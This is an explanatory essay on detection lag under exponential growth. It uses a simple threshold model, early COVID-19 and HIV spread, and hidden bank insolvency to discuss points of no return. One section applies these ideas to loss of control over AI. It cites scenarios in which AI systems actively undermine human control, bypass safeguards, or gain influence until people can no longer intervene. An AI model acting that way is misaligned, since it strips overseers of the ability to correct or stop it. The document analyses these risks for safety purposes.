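# Detection lag under exponential growth: what pandemics, committed warming and hidden bank insolvency show about losing control of AI

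## How can an outcome be settled before anyone sees it?

Detection lag is the time between a harmful process reaching a given size and people recognising that it has. Some lag is unavoidable. A laboratory takes days to return a test result, a statistical office takes months to publish an estimate, and an auditor may visit once a year. For many problems the lag does little harm, because the problem barely grows before people find it. The lag becomes dangerous when the harm grows or accumulates in the meantime, especially if nobody can reverse it past a certain size. The harm may then pass that size before the figures look alarming.

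Epidemiologists, climate scientists and bank regulators have each faced a version of this problem. Infections spread before anyone counts the deaths that follow, gases build up in the atmosphere before they do visible damage, and banks lose their capital before depositors run. Some researchers fear that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. The older cases are much better documented, and most of the vocabulary for describing the problem comes from them.

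Part of the detection lag is observation delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the data. Someone who catches a virus today will enter the hospital figures, if at all, only after falling ill, seeking care and testing positive. The rest of the lag is the time that people reading the figures may need to believe them. Response delay follows, and is the time between recognising a problem and countermeasures taking effect. A government has to choose and announce a measure, and then people have to comply.

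### How fast a problem grows

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at a regular interval, called its doubling time. Ten doublings turn one case into 1,024, so an outbreak that people first notice at about a thousand cases has already doubled about ten times.

An outbreak of an infectious disease grows if its reproduction number, R, is above one and shrinks if it is below. R is the average number of new cases that one case causes. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) uses R to express the effect of delay. A generation is the time from one infection to the infections it causes. Each generation of delay multiplies the size of the outbreak by about R, so if measures come k generations late, the outbreak is about R^k times larger.

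The reproduction number, R, doesn't measure how fast an outbreak grows. If every case causes two more, the outbreak doubles once per generation, but a generation might last 5 days or 2.5. Either way, the authorities have to prevent half of all transmission to stop the growth, but with the shorter generation they have half as long to do it. For this reason, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) argued in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* that the growth rate and the delay before detection are often a better guide to when to act than a precise value of R. They were referring to European outbreaks in which confirmed cases doubled about every three days and new measures typically took at least nine days to show any effect.

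### A threshold and two delays

A small model brings these quantities together. Suppose that something harmful doubles every T days, and that people take notice when their figures show it at size D. The figures arrive L days late, which is the observation delay, and action takes effect M days after that, which is the response delay. Growth continues throughout, so the size at the moment when action takes effect is

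D × 2^((L + M)/T)

Let C be the largest size that people can still reverse. In an epidemic, this might be the number of cases contact tracers can follow. Control is possible only if the result of the formula is below C.

If D = 1,000, C = 10,000, L = 7 and M = 8, the two delays add up to 15 days. If the quantity doubles every 5 days, it doubles three times in that period and reaches 8,000, so control narrowly holds. If it doubles every 2.5 days, it doubles six times and reaches 64,000, more than six times the limit. The table counts days from the moment when the true size reaches 1,000.

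| | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| True size on day 7, when the figures show 1,000 | about 2,600 | about 7,000 |
| Day on which the true size passes 10,000 | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| Last day on which people can start to act in time | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| True size on day 15, when action takes effect | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| Result | control holds | control lost |

In the fast case, people first learn on day 7 that there is a problem. Its true size is then about 7,000, still below the limit of 10,000, so it would look reversible even to an observer with perfect information. But action that starts on day 7 takes effect on day 15, and the quantity passes the limit on day 8.3. The point of no return, after which the available actions can no longer prevent the outcome, came about seven hours after the quantity reached 1,000 and almost a week before that size appeared in the figures.

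Rearranging the condition makes it easier to see what would help. Control requires that

L + M < T × log₂(C/D)

The right-hand side is the time the process takes to grow from a noticeable size to an irreversible one. With C ten times D, that is 3.3 doublings, so people can keep control despite 15 days of delay only if the doubling time is longer than about 4.5 days. Each day cut from either delay gives them a full extra day. Better sensitivity adds time more slowly, since halving D adds only one doubling time, or 2.5 days in the fast case. A large improvement can still be enough. If people noticed the fast process at 100 instead of 1,000, it would stand at 6,400 when action took effect, and they would keep control. They would also keep control with instant data, since with L at zero and M still at 8, the size would be about 9,200, just below C.

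The model is optimistic because it assumes that the response stops the spread completely, which real measures often fail to do. Contreras and colleagues point out that measures that leave R above one only slow the growth, which delays the wave of infections but doesn't prevent it. In the slow case above, suppose that a generation lasts 5 days and that the action on day 15 reduces R from 2 to 1.2. The outbreak then grows from 8,000 past the limit of 10,000 in about six days.

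Repeated correction cannot fully make up for late data. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak that starts with 100 exposed people, using a rule that keeps adjusting restrictions to the latest case counts. Replacing 14-day-old counts from hospital tests with 2-day-old counts from rapid public testing reduced cumulative cases by 80 per cent and the average level of restrictions by 6.7 per cent. With older data, the rule detects the outbreak later and has to react more cautiously, because a strong reaction to figures from two weeks ago tends to overshoot. The size of the effect is specific to this simulation, but the limit that delay places on feedback is a general result of control theory, and tuning the rule cannot remove it.

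In other respects the model is too pessimistic. A constant doubling time describes only one phase of an epidemic, which slows as people become immune or change their behaviour. Chance also matters while numbers are small, so a process that nobody has detected may end on its own. Contreras and colleagues note that most jumps of a pathogen from animals to people lead to no sustained spread.

### Harm that follows a different course

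Some of the best-known cases of late discovery do not fit the formula, and for differing reasons.

Unlike in the model, trouble keeps getting worse after growth stops if the damage comes from a stock that outlasts its cause. If natural processes removed a chemical from the air at 1 per cent a year, and every factory stopped releasing it today, half of it would still be there after 69 years, and it would do harm all that time. This does not require exponential growth, as a steady release over decades would have the same result. Commitment is the future change that past causes will still produce under a stated intervention, such as ending all emissions today. The intervention must be stated because warming that would follow even if carbon dioxide emissions stopped at once (the zero-emissions commitment) is different from warming that will follow because governments are slow to cut them. The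 chemicals that damage the ozone layer are another persistent stock.

A bank is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, whether or not its accounts measure those assets correctly. For example, a bank might owe 95 million and value its loans at 100 million, so its accounts report 5 million of capital. If the borrowers will repay only 90 million, the bank is insolvent by 5 million, but it can keep meeting withdrawals for years if few depositors want their money at the same time. Publishing the same accounts more quickly would not reveal the loss, because the loss is not in them. The observation delay has no fixed length and lasts until somebody revalues the loans. Even then, a regulator who knows about the loss may choose not to act on it, a policy called forbearance, which lets an insolvent or undercapitalised bank keep operating.

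A bank run departs from the model in another way, because there may be no steady growth to measure beforehand. Each depositor has a reason to withdraw as soon as she expects the others to, so depositors who have stayed calm for years can change their minds almost together, and a publicly known weakness can become a run within two days. News of the loss may be what prompts depositors to withdraw, so earlier public detection can make the bank fail sooner.

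### Loss of control over AI

Loss of control over AI means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both cases in which people passively give up control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it to pursue their own goals.

Published definitions of loss of control differ on how final the loss must be. The Singapore document requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses Bengio and colleagues' wording, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He treats these as separate problems because only the first allows a recovery plan. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed the literature for Apollo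 Research, an AI safety organisation, and found no consensus. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. The paper rates twelve scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt, and derives three degrees of loss. The mildest, deviation, covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control is very damaging and hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

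*Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that the early literature on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. That view implies that the model has a definite limit C. The paper itself treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so a chatbot that bypasses one of its safeguards technically counts as an instance. If that is right, reversal may become gradually harder, and any single value of C is a simplification.

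In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains how the decisive date can come before the visible disaster. He estimates a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. That estimate includes cases, such as climate change with very delayed effects, in which the world has passed the point of no return but the worst has not yet happened. Ord said attention should go to "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. He gave the example of an asteroid, for which the critical time is the last moment when a programme to deflect it could still succeed, or when people could still store enough food. On his definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment, when humanity loses its potential, even if the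 deaths come later.

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, quotes this remark and applies it to AI. He argues that the date that matters is the day people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before AI systems hold any political power, and years before common forecasting milestones such as a doubling of world output within four years. In the first of his three examples, a developer keeps a superhuman AI system confined, but nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals, and rivals will build and release their own before anyone can convince them of the danger. In the second, many weaker systems work throughout the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects will not take the risk seriously.

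These are sketches, and Kokotajlo gives no measurements for them. Hidden growth also matters less in them than in the worked example. In the first two, people can see the danger reasonably well but lack the time or support to respond, so the problem is M more than L. The third is worse because the harm itself lengthens the response delay.

The threshold-and-delay model shows that the point of no return can come before the visible event, but not that this happens with AI. To establish that, someone would have to identify the quantity that is growing, measure its doubling time, and specify the size at which people would notice it and the size at which they could no longer reverse it.

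A point of no return also depends on who is acting and by what means. In the fast case of the worked example, cutting the response delay from eight days to one would move the last useful moment to act from day 0.3 to day 7.3, just after the figures arrive, even if the growth stayed the same. In Ord's asteroid example, the deadline for deflecting the asteroid differs from the deadline for storing food. Kokotajlo defines his date relative to a particular group and its present influence. He adds that this influence might fade over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that it may have begun to fade years ago.

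## How much of the early COVID-19 epidemic went unseen, and what did the delay cost?

### From infection to published death

A fatal COVID-19 infection goes through several stages before the death appears in an official count, and each stage takes days. Wood (2020), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, collected published estimates of the incubation period and of the time from first symptoms to death. Pellis and colleagues estimated the time from symptoms to hospital. Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, allowed for a range of delays between a death and its publication. The table applies these figures to a person in Britain who caught the virus on 1 March 2020.

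| Event | Typical time | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | | 1 March |
| First symptoms | 6 days after infection | 7 March |
| Admission to hospital | 5 days after symptoms | 12 March |
| Death | 18 to 20 days after symptoms | 25 to 27 March |
| Death appears in official figures | 2 to 22 days after death | 27 March to 18 April |

A positive test would usually have come after admission, because from 13 March the UK told people with symptoms to isolate at home and tested them only if they needed hospital treatment. The national lockdown began on 24 March, so it was already in force when this person died.

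Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. About 95 per cent of people develop symptoms between 2 and 11 days after infection. In Singapore, the average wait between symptoms and hospital was only 2.6 days. The early estimates of the time to death came from three studies of 24 to 41 patients each.

### Testing only travellers

Most infected people never needed hospital care, so officials could find them only by testing more widely. In January and February 2020 they mostly tested travellers. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020) reports that until 27 February the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave testing priority to people who had been in an affected area or had been in contact with a known case. Until 24 February, only travel to China qualified. Laboratories did not routinely test anyone else with a respiratory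 illness.

Between 19 January and 27 February the United States reported 59 confirmed cases, all in people with relevant travel or a known contact. Someone infected by a stranger in Seattle didn't qualify for a test, so the record would have looked much the same whether or not the virus was spreading locally.

The focus on China also soon became outdated. Davis and colleagues estimate that travellers from mainland China may have helped start outbreaks in January but mattered little afterwards. Up to the end of April, other European countries and domestic travel within Europe accounted for an estimated 84 per cent of introductions into Spain and 58 per cent of those into the UK. British guidance was slow to reflect this. At the end of February, according to *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak*, it asked travellers from Hubei province, Iran and South Korea to isolate on arrival.

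A shortage of tests then limited what broader rules could have achieved. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, note that the UK tested no patients outside hospitals between 12 March and 28 April and did not approach full testing capacity until mid-June.

### What fraction of infections came to light?

Davis and colleagues tried to reconstruct the hidden part of the epidemic with a computer model of global travel. The model divides the world into more than 3,200 local populations in about 200 countries, each centred on a major transport hub. Airline and commuting data determine how many people move between them. Within each population, people who catch the virus become infectious after a delay, then recover or die. Chance affects each step, so results vary from run to run.

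The researchers started each run with 20 infections in Wuhan between 15 November and 1 December 2019. They tried many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs that roughly matched the number of cases other countries had found in travellers from China by 21 January, after allowing for the cases most countries missed. They also required Italy to be the first European country with sustained local spread, which fits the epidemiological evidence. The remaining runs give a range of histories consistent with what people knew.

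Davis and colleagues compared these histories with official case counts and estimated that surveillance had detected 9 in 1,000 American infections by 8 March 2020 (90 per cent interval 1 to 35) and 35 in 1,000 European infections (4 to 90). By 14 March, as testing expanded, the estimates had risen to 17 in 1,000 for the US and 77 in 1,000 for Europe. The researchers also used the model to estimate when local transmission began, defined as the first day with at least ten new infections. The median estimate is in the week of 19 January for California and near the end of January for Italy, France, Germany and the UK. The UK reported its first cases on 31 January.

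Delay explains part of the gap between infections and cases. If infections double every three days and take nine days to reach a test, seven-eighths of the people infected so far have not had time to appear in the case counts. Even a system that eventually found everyone would have counted only 125 in 1,000 by that point. The American estimate of 9 in 1,000 is about 14 times lower, and the European one is less than 4 times lower. On this rough reckoning, the rest of the gap is people nobody tested. At the same doubling time, the American rate means that case counts were about 20 days behind infections.

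The intervals are wide, and the highest American value is 35 times the lowest. The model's estimates correlate well with reported cases across states and countries, but the correlation would be the same if every estimate were twice as high, so it mainly confirms which places had larger outbreaks. Antibody surveys are a better check on the overall level because they detect past infections in people who weren't tested at the time, and Davis and colleagues compared their results with 20 of these surveys.

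Virus genomes offer separate evidence of hidden spread. The virus acquires about two mutations a month as it spreads, so researchers can estimate when a group of related samples last had a common ancestor. Bedford and colleagues compared 455 genomes collected in Washington State up to 15 March and found that 384 belonged to a single branch, which suggests that most early cases came from one introduction. The branch's common ancestor probably dates from 2 February (range 22 January to 10 February), and the branch doubled in size about every 3.4 days. Doctors identified the first case in a non-traveller on 28 February, after an estimated three to six weeks of undetected spread.

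The same researchers also tested stored swabs that the Seattle Flu Study had collected from people with respiratory illness. All 5,270 samples from 1 January to 20 February were negative. The first positive sample dated from 21 February, a week before the official discovery. The virus was still so rare that even testing thousands of people regardless of travel might have found the outbreak only about a week earlier. With a doubling time of 3.4 days, though, the outbreak would have been about a quarter of the size at that point.

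### Eightfold growth before a measure shows

Early publications, mostly based on data from Wuhan, suggested that cases doubled every five to seven days. Pellis and colleagues found an average doubling time of three days in European countries before strong restrictions began, with national figures ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Because testing rules can distort case counts, they also examined Italian hospital and intensive care figures and found similarly fast growth. Missing a constant share of cases would not affect the result, since a count that always includes only one case in ten still doubles at the same rate.

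After the UK introduced self-isolation for people with symptoms on 13 March, confirmed cases continued to grow at their previous rate for about nine days. Much the same happened in Italy after the government closed schools nationally on 5 March. With cases doubling every three days, they could grow eightfold before anyone could tell whether a measure had worked. If it hadn't, a stricter one would need another nine days to show an effect. With a doubling time of six days, cases would grow less than threefold in nine days.

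In Britain, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, had assumed a doubling time of five to six days and believed the UK was two to four weeks behind Italy. On 20 March, Pellis and colleagues and a separate team at Public Health England, a government agency, both presented estimates of about three days to SAGE's modelling subgroup. SAGE quickly revised its figures, and the government closed pubs and restaurants that day. On 23 March, Pellis and colleagues presented the nine-day delay, which meant hospitals were likely to exceed their planned limits even if the government intervened immediately. The prime minister announced the lockdown that evening.

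The growth rate and the delay are also easier to measure than the reproduction number, because researchers can estimate both directly from dated cases, whereas the reproduction number depends on a model of when infected people pass on the virus. Pellis and colleagues found that a growth rate of 0.25 a day was compatible with initial reproduction numbers between 2 and 5, depending mainly on how much transmission happened before symptoms. Published estimates for Britain differed even more. Dropkin (2020), in *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0*, converted a growth rate of 0.254 a day into a reproduction number of 6.94. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, estimated 2.8 for England.

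Even a correct value of R can mislead people about how hard the virus is to control. If R is 4, authorities must prevent three-quarters of transmission, but isolating people with symptoms could be enough if nobody infects others before symptoms start. If R is 2, they need to prevent only half, but they may have to quarantine people who feel well if most transmission happens before symptoms. Pellis and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the growth rate isn't enough to choose a measure either.

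### Working back from one death

A rough calculation shows how much a single death can reveal. Suppose that 1 per cent of infections are fatal, that death comes 20 days after infection, and that infections double every three days. One death then implies about 100 infections by the time that person caught the virus. Those infections have since doubled 6.7 times, so the total on the day of the death is

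100 × 2^(20/3) ≈ 10,000

This is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular place. The fatality rate is realistic, since Knock and colleagues put it at 1.00 per cent in England at the start of the first wave. The answer depends a lot on the other two numbers. With the six-day doubling time that SAGE had been using, the same death would imply only about 1,000 infections.

The estimate depends on how much the delay between infection and death varies, as well as on its average. In a fast-growing epidemic, recent infections greatly outnumber older ones, so people who die unusually quickly account for a large share of early deaths. Using only the averages in the table, which add up to at least 24 days, would raise the estimate to about 26,000. Accounting for the variation in the studies that Wood collected brings it down to roughly 6,000.

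The number of unseen infections also depends on chance. The first fatal infection has about a one in ten chance of being among the first ten infections in a place, and a one in ten chance of coming after the first 229. With a 20-day delay, 10 infections grow to about 1,000 by the day of the death, and 229 grow to about 23,000. The calculation also assumes that the person who died caught the virus locally.

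England recorded its first COVID-19 death on 5 March, 18 days before the lockdown announcement. At a constant three-day doubling time, infections would have grown 64-fold in between.

### The cost of a week

Knock and colleagues estimated what would have happened if England's lockdown had started on a different date. They modelled transmission in the community and in care homes, along with the sickest patients' treatment in hospital. They fitted the model separately to seven regions using deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and antibody surveys, then reran it with the lockdown date changed.

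| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Changing the start of the lockdown by a week mattered much more than changing its end by a week. Knock and colleagues estimate that lifting the lockdown two weeks earlier would have added 9,400 deaths by 2 December, though their interval includes no increase. They also warn that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier, because fewer people would have been immune.

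The effects in the table are smaller than unrestrained growth would produce. A three-day doubling time means a fivefold increase in seven days, but the model gives only about 1.9 times as many deaths for the actual date as for the earlier one. One likely reason is that growth had already slowed by then. On 16 March the government advised people to avoid social contact and work from home, and many did.

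Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, simulated what would have happened if both the voluntary measures and the lockdown had come a week earlier. They divided the growth in confirmed hospital cases into three periods and moved the boundaries back by seven days. Cases initially grew by about 21 per cent a day, or nearly fourfold in a week, so the simulation produced 74 per cent fewer cases by 1 June. It also produced about 34,000 fewer deaths and cut the time needed in lockdown from 69 days to 35. The estimate of deaths assumes that the same proportion of people with confirmed cases would have died.

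In November 2025 the UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, published its findings on how the country's four governments made decisions. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". She said that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or approximately 23,000. The number and closing date match Knock and colleagues' estimate. Hallett gave only the central figure, but their model's interval for the earlier lockdown implies a reduction of between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

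Hallett concluded that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. There would at least have been time to see whether those milder measures were working. In her view, the governments had no choice but to lock down by late March because of their own earlier decisions, but she was not arguing for lockdowns in general.

### Were infections already falling?

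Knock and colleagues concluded that only a full lockdown brought R below one. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, disagrees. He worked backwards from daily deaths, which are more reliable than case counts, using the typical times between infection and death. In his reconstruction, fatal infections in the UK were falling substantially before full lockdown began on 24 March. Sweden never imposed a full lockdown, and fatal infections there appear to have peaked only a day or two after the UK's.

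Wood's method assumes that infections change fairly smoothly, so it might turn a sudden drop on the day of the lockdown into an earlier, gentler decline. He tested this with simulated data in which infections doubled every three days until the lockdown and then fell at once to a fifth of their peak. The method placed the peak two to three days before the lockdown, although the true peak was the day before. Wood then adjusted the method until it dated the simulated peak correctly. When he applied the adjusted version to real hospital deaths, the results still suggested that infections had started to fall before the lockdown.

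Deaths from infections caught in hospital could distort the curve, and improvements in treatment could mean the true peak came up to a day later than estimated. Wood says his analysis "does not absolutely prove" that the decline came before the lockdown, though he considers the evidence very strong. He also accepts that the lockdown reduced transmission further.

Wood and Wit then rebuilt Knock and colleagues' model. The original let the trend in transmission change at only 12 dates, chosen to match government announcements and interventions. Wood and Wit let it change at any time, which alone lowered the estimate of R just before the lockdown to around one. They also increased the average time from infection to symptoms from 4.6 to 5.8 days, and the time from symptoms to hospital from 4 to 6.5 days, arguing that the original had taken both figures incorrectly from its sources. With these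 changes, R probably fell below one some days before the lockdown.

A longer assumed delay has this effect because it dates the infections behind each hospital admission earlier. Britain moved from self-isolation for people with symptoms to a full lockdown in only 11 days, so an error of a few days can change which measure gets the credit.

Wood and Wit conclude that the model is not a sound basis for estimating how many people would have died with a different lockdown date. If R was already below one before the lockdown, the lockdown cannot have brought it there. The model's measure of transmission also combines the effects of government restrictions, the weather and people's own choices, so nobody can use it to estimate the effect of changing only one. They also cite a survey that tested a random sample of people for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms began. Its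 results put the peak of infections about nine days before the lockdown, although they depend on people remembering dates correctly.

Arnold and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. In their analysis, confirmed cases grew by about 6 per cent a day under the voluntary measures and started to fall only between 3 and 7 April. With about 11 days from infection to hospital, this implies that infections kept growing until roughly the start of the lockdown. However, their model allows only two changes in the growth rate and looks for each in the three weeks after a government measure, so it could miss a gradual decline. In its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the inquiry also rejected critics' claim that the four governments were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March.

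Wood's argument weakens the case that a full lockdown was necessary, and with it the figure of 23,000, but it doesn't show that delay was harmless. If milder measures stopped the growth in mid-March, introducing them a week earlier would have stopped it when the epidemic was several times smaller. The benefit would have been smaller if people were mainly reacting to alarming news, because a government can't simply bring that reaction forward. Wood thinks that testing random samples of people before the lockdown would have shown whether the existing restrictions were working, and might later have allowed the government to lift the lockdown sooner. On that view, the delay in observing the epidemic may have led Britain both to act too late and to impose more restrictions than it needed.

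### Acting on few visible cases

International comparisons conflict on the value of acting early. Davis and colleagues found that places with fewer reported cases when restrictions began also had fewer total infections by July. Both figures are totals, though, so large countries tend to have higher numbers for both. A critic in UnHerd (2025) rejected the inquiry's estimate and cited a *Health Economics* study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that adopted lockdown policies earlier. These comparisons depend heavily on how "early" is defined. Italy was the first European country to impose a national lockdown, on 9 March, but it had already recorded 366 deaths by then.

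India announced a national lockdown on 24 March, at a much earlier stage of its recorded epidemic, with 434 confirmed cases and no deaths in the international figures. Wood and Wit quote an estimate by the Indian government and a public health foundation that the lockdown prevented 80,000 deaths. They also quote a UNICEF estimate that containment measures, particularly during the lockdown, led to about 150,000 additional child deaths and 60,000 stillbirths. On these figures, locking down before the epidemic was visible saved lives but may have caused more deaths than it prevented.

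Scotland had better results with narrower measures in the autumn of 2020. Hallett found that it responded to local outbreaks quickly and strictly, so cases grew more gradually than elsewhere in the UK and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. But the more transmissible Alpha variant emerged in Kent and spread across all four nations by the end of the year, and Scotland returned to lockdown in January.

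Worobey and colleagues found that health authorities had eliminated early introductions of the virus in Germany and on the American west coast, according to a summary published with Bedford and colleagues' paper. Few people recognised these successes at the time. In February travellers brought the virus back, and it spread with less rigorous follow-up.

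## How did HIV spread for decades before AIDS was recognised?

Acquired immunodeficiency syndrome (AIDS) is the late stage of infection with the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV), which slowly weakens the immune system until normally harmless microbes can kill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the first report of it, *Pneumocystis Pneumonia*, on 5 June 1981, a short notice about five young gay men in Los Angeles. By then, HIV had been spreading among people for about sixty years, and in the United States for about ten.

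### From Kinshasa to San Francisco

HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus that hunters probably caught in south-eastern Cameroon, where chimpanzees carry the strains closest to pandemic HIV. *The early spread and epidemic ignition of HIV-1 in human populations* (Faria and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the virus then travelled by river ferry to Kinshasa, now the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The African and Haitian dates in the table are that paper's estimates from virus genes. The American dates come from *1970s and ‘Patient 0’ HIV-1 genomes illuminate early HIV/AIDS history* (Worobey, Watts and colleagues, 2016).

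| Event | Estimated date | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor of the pandemic strain, in Kinshasa | 1920 | 1909 to 1930 |
| Faster growth begins in central Africa | 1960 | 1952 to 1968 |
| Arrival in Haiti | 1964 | 1960 to 1967 |
| Arrival in New York from the Caribbean | 1971 | 1969 to 1973 |
| Arrival in San Francisco from New York | about 1976 | |
| First published report of AIDS | June 1981 | |

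Until about 1960, infections in central Africa doubled roughly every seven years, only slightly faster than Kinshasa's population grew. The doubling time then fell to about 2.6 years. Faria and colleagues think unsterilised injections at clinics for sexually transmitted diseases, or changes in the city's sex trade, may explain the faster spread. Another strain of HIV, group O, has a common ancestor from about 1926 and spread at a similar rate until 1960, but its growth never sped up and it remains largely confined to Cameroon and its neighbours. Decades of undetected spread were therefore not enough to produce a pandemic.

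In the United States the virus spread much faster. Worobey and colleagues estimate that early infections there doubled about every ten months (0.86 years).

### Dating an ancestor that nobody sampled

*Viral Phylodynamics* notes that almost no surveillance data exist for the early decades. These dates therefore depend on the molecular clock, the method that also dated Washington State's COVID-19 outbreak. HIV mutates at a fairly steady rate, so samples from later years have usually accumulated more mutations since their common ancestor. The increase per year gives the mutation rate, and extending the trend back to zero mutations gives the ancestor's date. In practice, a computer tries many possible family trees, lets the rate vary between branches, and reports the range of dates that fit the data.

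Faria and colleagues estimated that each position in the genetic code changed at a rate of 0.00326 a year. Their gene fragments averaged 391 positions, so each lineage gained little more than one mutation a year. Tracing such a slow trend from 1980s samples back to 1920 could produce large errors, so older samples are valuable.

The two oldest known samples of HIV-1 both come from Kinshasa. One dates from 1959. *Direct evidence of extensive diversity of HIV-1 in Kinshasa by 1960* (Worobey et al., 2008) describes the other, which comes from a woman's lymph node. According to *Next-Generation Sequencing Reveals Continued Circulation of Rare HIV-1 Subtypes*, their genetic sequences are only 88 per cent identical. At Faria and colleagues' rate, two separate lineages diverge by about 0.65 per cent a year, so a 12 per cent difference takes at least 18 years. This rough calculation puts the common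 ancestor no later than the early 1940s. The true date is earlier, because a position that mutates twice still counts as one difference.

To test their clock, Faria and colleagues treated the date of the 1959 sample as unknown. The model's central estimate was 1958, only a year off, but the interval ran from 1946 to 1970, so it could not date a single sample precisely. The ancestor's date is also uncertain. Earlier estimates ranged from 1884 to 1924, and leaving out two of the virus's main subtypes moved Faria and colleagues' estimate from 1920 to 1926. Two strains in the same person can also swap genetic material, which makes the family tree harder to reconstruct, but in simulations with about ten times the reported rate of swapping, the variance of the estimated date rose by only about 5 per cent.

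A molecular clock dates the last common ancestor of the surviving HIV lineages. The virus jumped from chimpanzees to humans earlier, so the clock cannot date the first human infection.

### Why nobody noticed

HIV infection usually causes no obvious illness for years. Among gay men, the incubation period (the time from infection to AIDS) averaged close to ten years. Patients then died of pneumonia, cancers and other conditions that doctors already knew, so their death certificates gave no sign of a new virus. The Kinshasa lymph node came from a 28-year-old and, according to i-Base (2008), belonged to a collection of samples from people whose illnesses doctors could not diagnose.

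Many of the people at highest risk also had little contact with doctors. Faria and colleagues suggest that the virus first took hold in small groups such as sex workers and their clients. Medical records from Congo after independence are scarce. In the United States, the virus spread among people who injected drugs as well as gay men. But closer medical attention would not have revealed the infection itself, because no test could exist until researchers isolated the virus in 1983. For example, thousands of gay men in San Francisco gave blood for medical research in the late 1970s, and some already had HIV.

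Doctors noticed AIDS in 1981 because one of its complications, *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, almost never occurred in the United States except in people with severely weakened immune systems. A handful of cases in young men was enough to raise the alarm. The CDC was the country's only supplier of pentamidine, an unlicensed drug for the pneumonia, and the employee who distributed it had told colleagues about requests for similar patients in New York. A second report in July added 10 cases of the pneumonia and 26 of Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer. By August, according to the Bay Area Reporter, the count had passed 100.

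The long incubation period then misled the investigators. CDC linked 40 patients in ten cities through their sexual contacts and estimated that symptoms began 10.5 months after infection. If that had been right, infections would have doubled only about once before symptoms appeared. Worobey and colleagues think the study almost certainly recorded the men's contacts years after they had caught the virus. One of the men became famous as "Patient Zero", the supposed source of the American epidemic, partly because someone misread the letter O, for "outside California", as a zero. His virus was a typical American strain of the time.

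### What the stored blood showed

Between 1978 and 1980, about 6,875 gay and bisexual men joined hepatitis B studies at City Clinic, a San Francisco clinic for sexually transmitted diseases. CDC had planned the research to test a vaccine, but turned it into a study of AIDS and invited the men back starting in October 1983 (Darrow, 2024, *The City Clinic Cohort Study*). Once an HIV antibody test existed, researchers could also test the blood taken for the hepatitis studies.

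CDC's *Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome in the San Francisco Cohort Study, 1978-1985* gives results for a representative sample of the men. The table uses the sample's percentages for the whole group.

| Date | Share with HIV antibodies | Implied number of men | AIDS cases reported so far | Infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 4.5% | 310 | none, as the disease was unknown | |
| 1984 | 67.3% | 4,600 | 166 | 28 |
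| August 1985 | 73.1% | 5,000 | 262 | 19 |

In 1978, three years before anyone described AIDS, about 300 men in one clinic's studies had HIV. Worobey and colleagues later tested 2,231 of the 1978 samples and found antibodies in 3.7 per cent, a similar result. In New York, 6.6 per cent of samples from a comparable study in 1978 and 1979 were positive. Blood from a vaccine trial in Amsterdam suggests that the virus reached gay men there at the end of the 1970s, according to *Translational HIV-1 research*.

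Men who attended such clinics were at unusually high risk, so the percentages do not apply to all gay men in these cities. Hessol, Lifson and colleagues (1989), in *Prevalence, incidence, and progression of human immunodeficiency virus infection*, studied 320 San Francisco men from the vaccine trials, which accepted only men with no sign of past hepatitis B. The share of this group with HIV rose from 0.3 per cent in 1978 to 50.9 per cent in 1988.

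### How many infections lay behind one case?

The ratios in the table come from a time when most of the men already had HIV and new infections had slowed. Earlier, while infections were doubling every 0.86 years, there were many more infections for each visible case.

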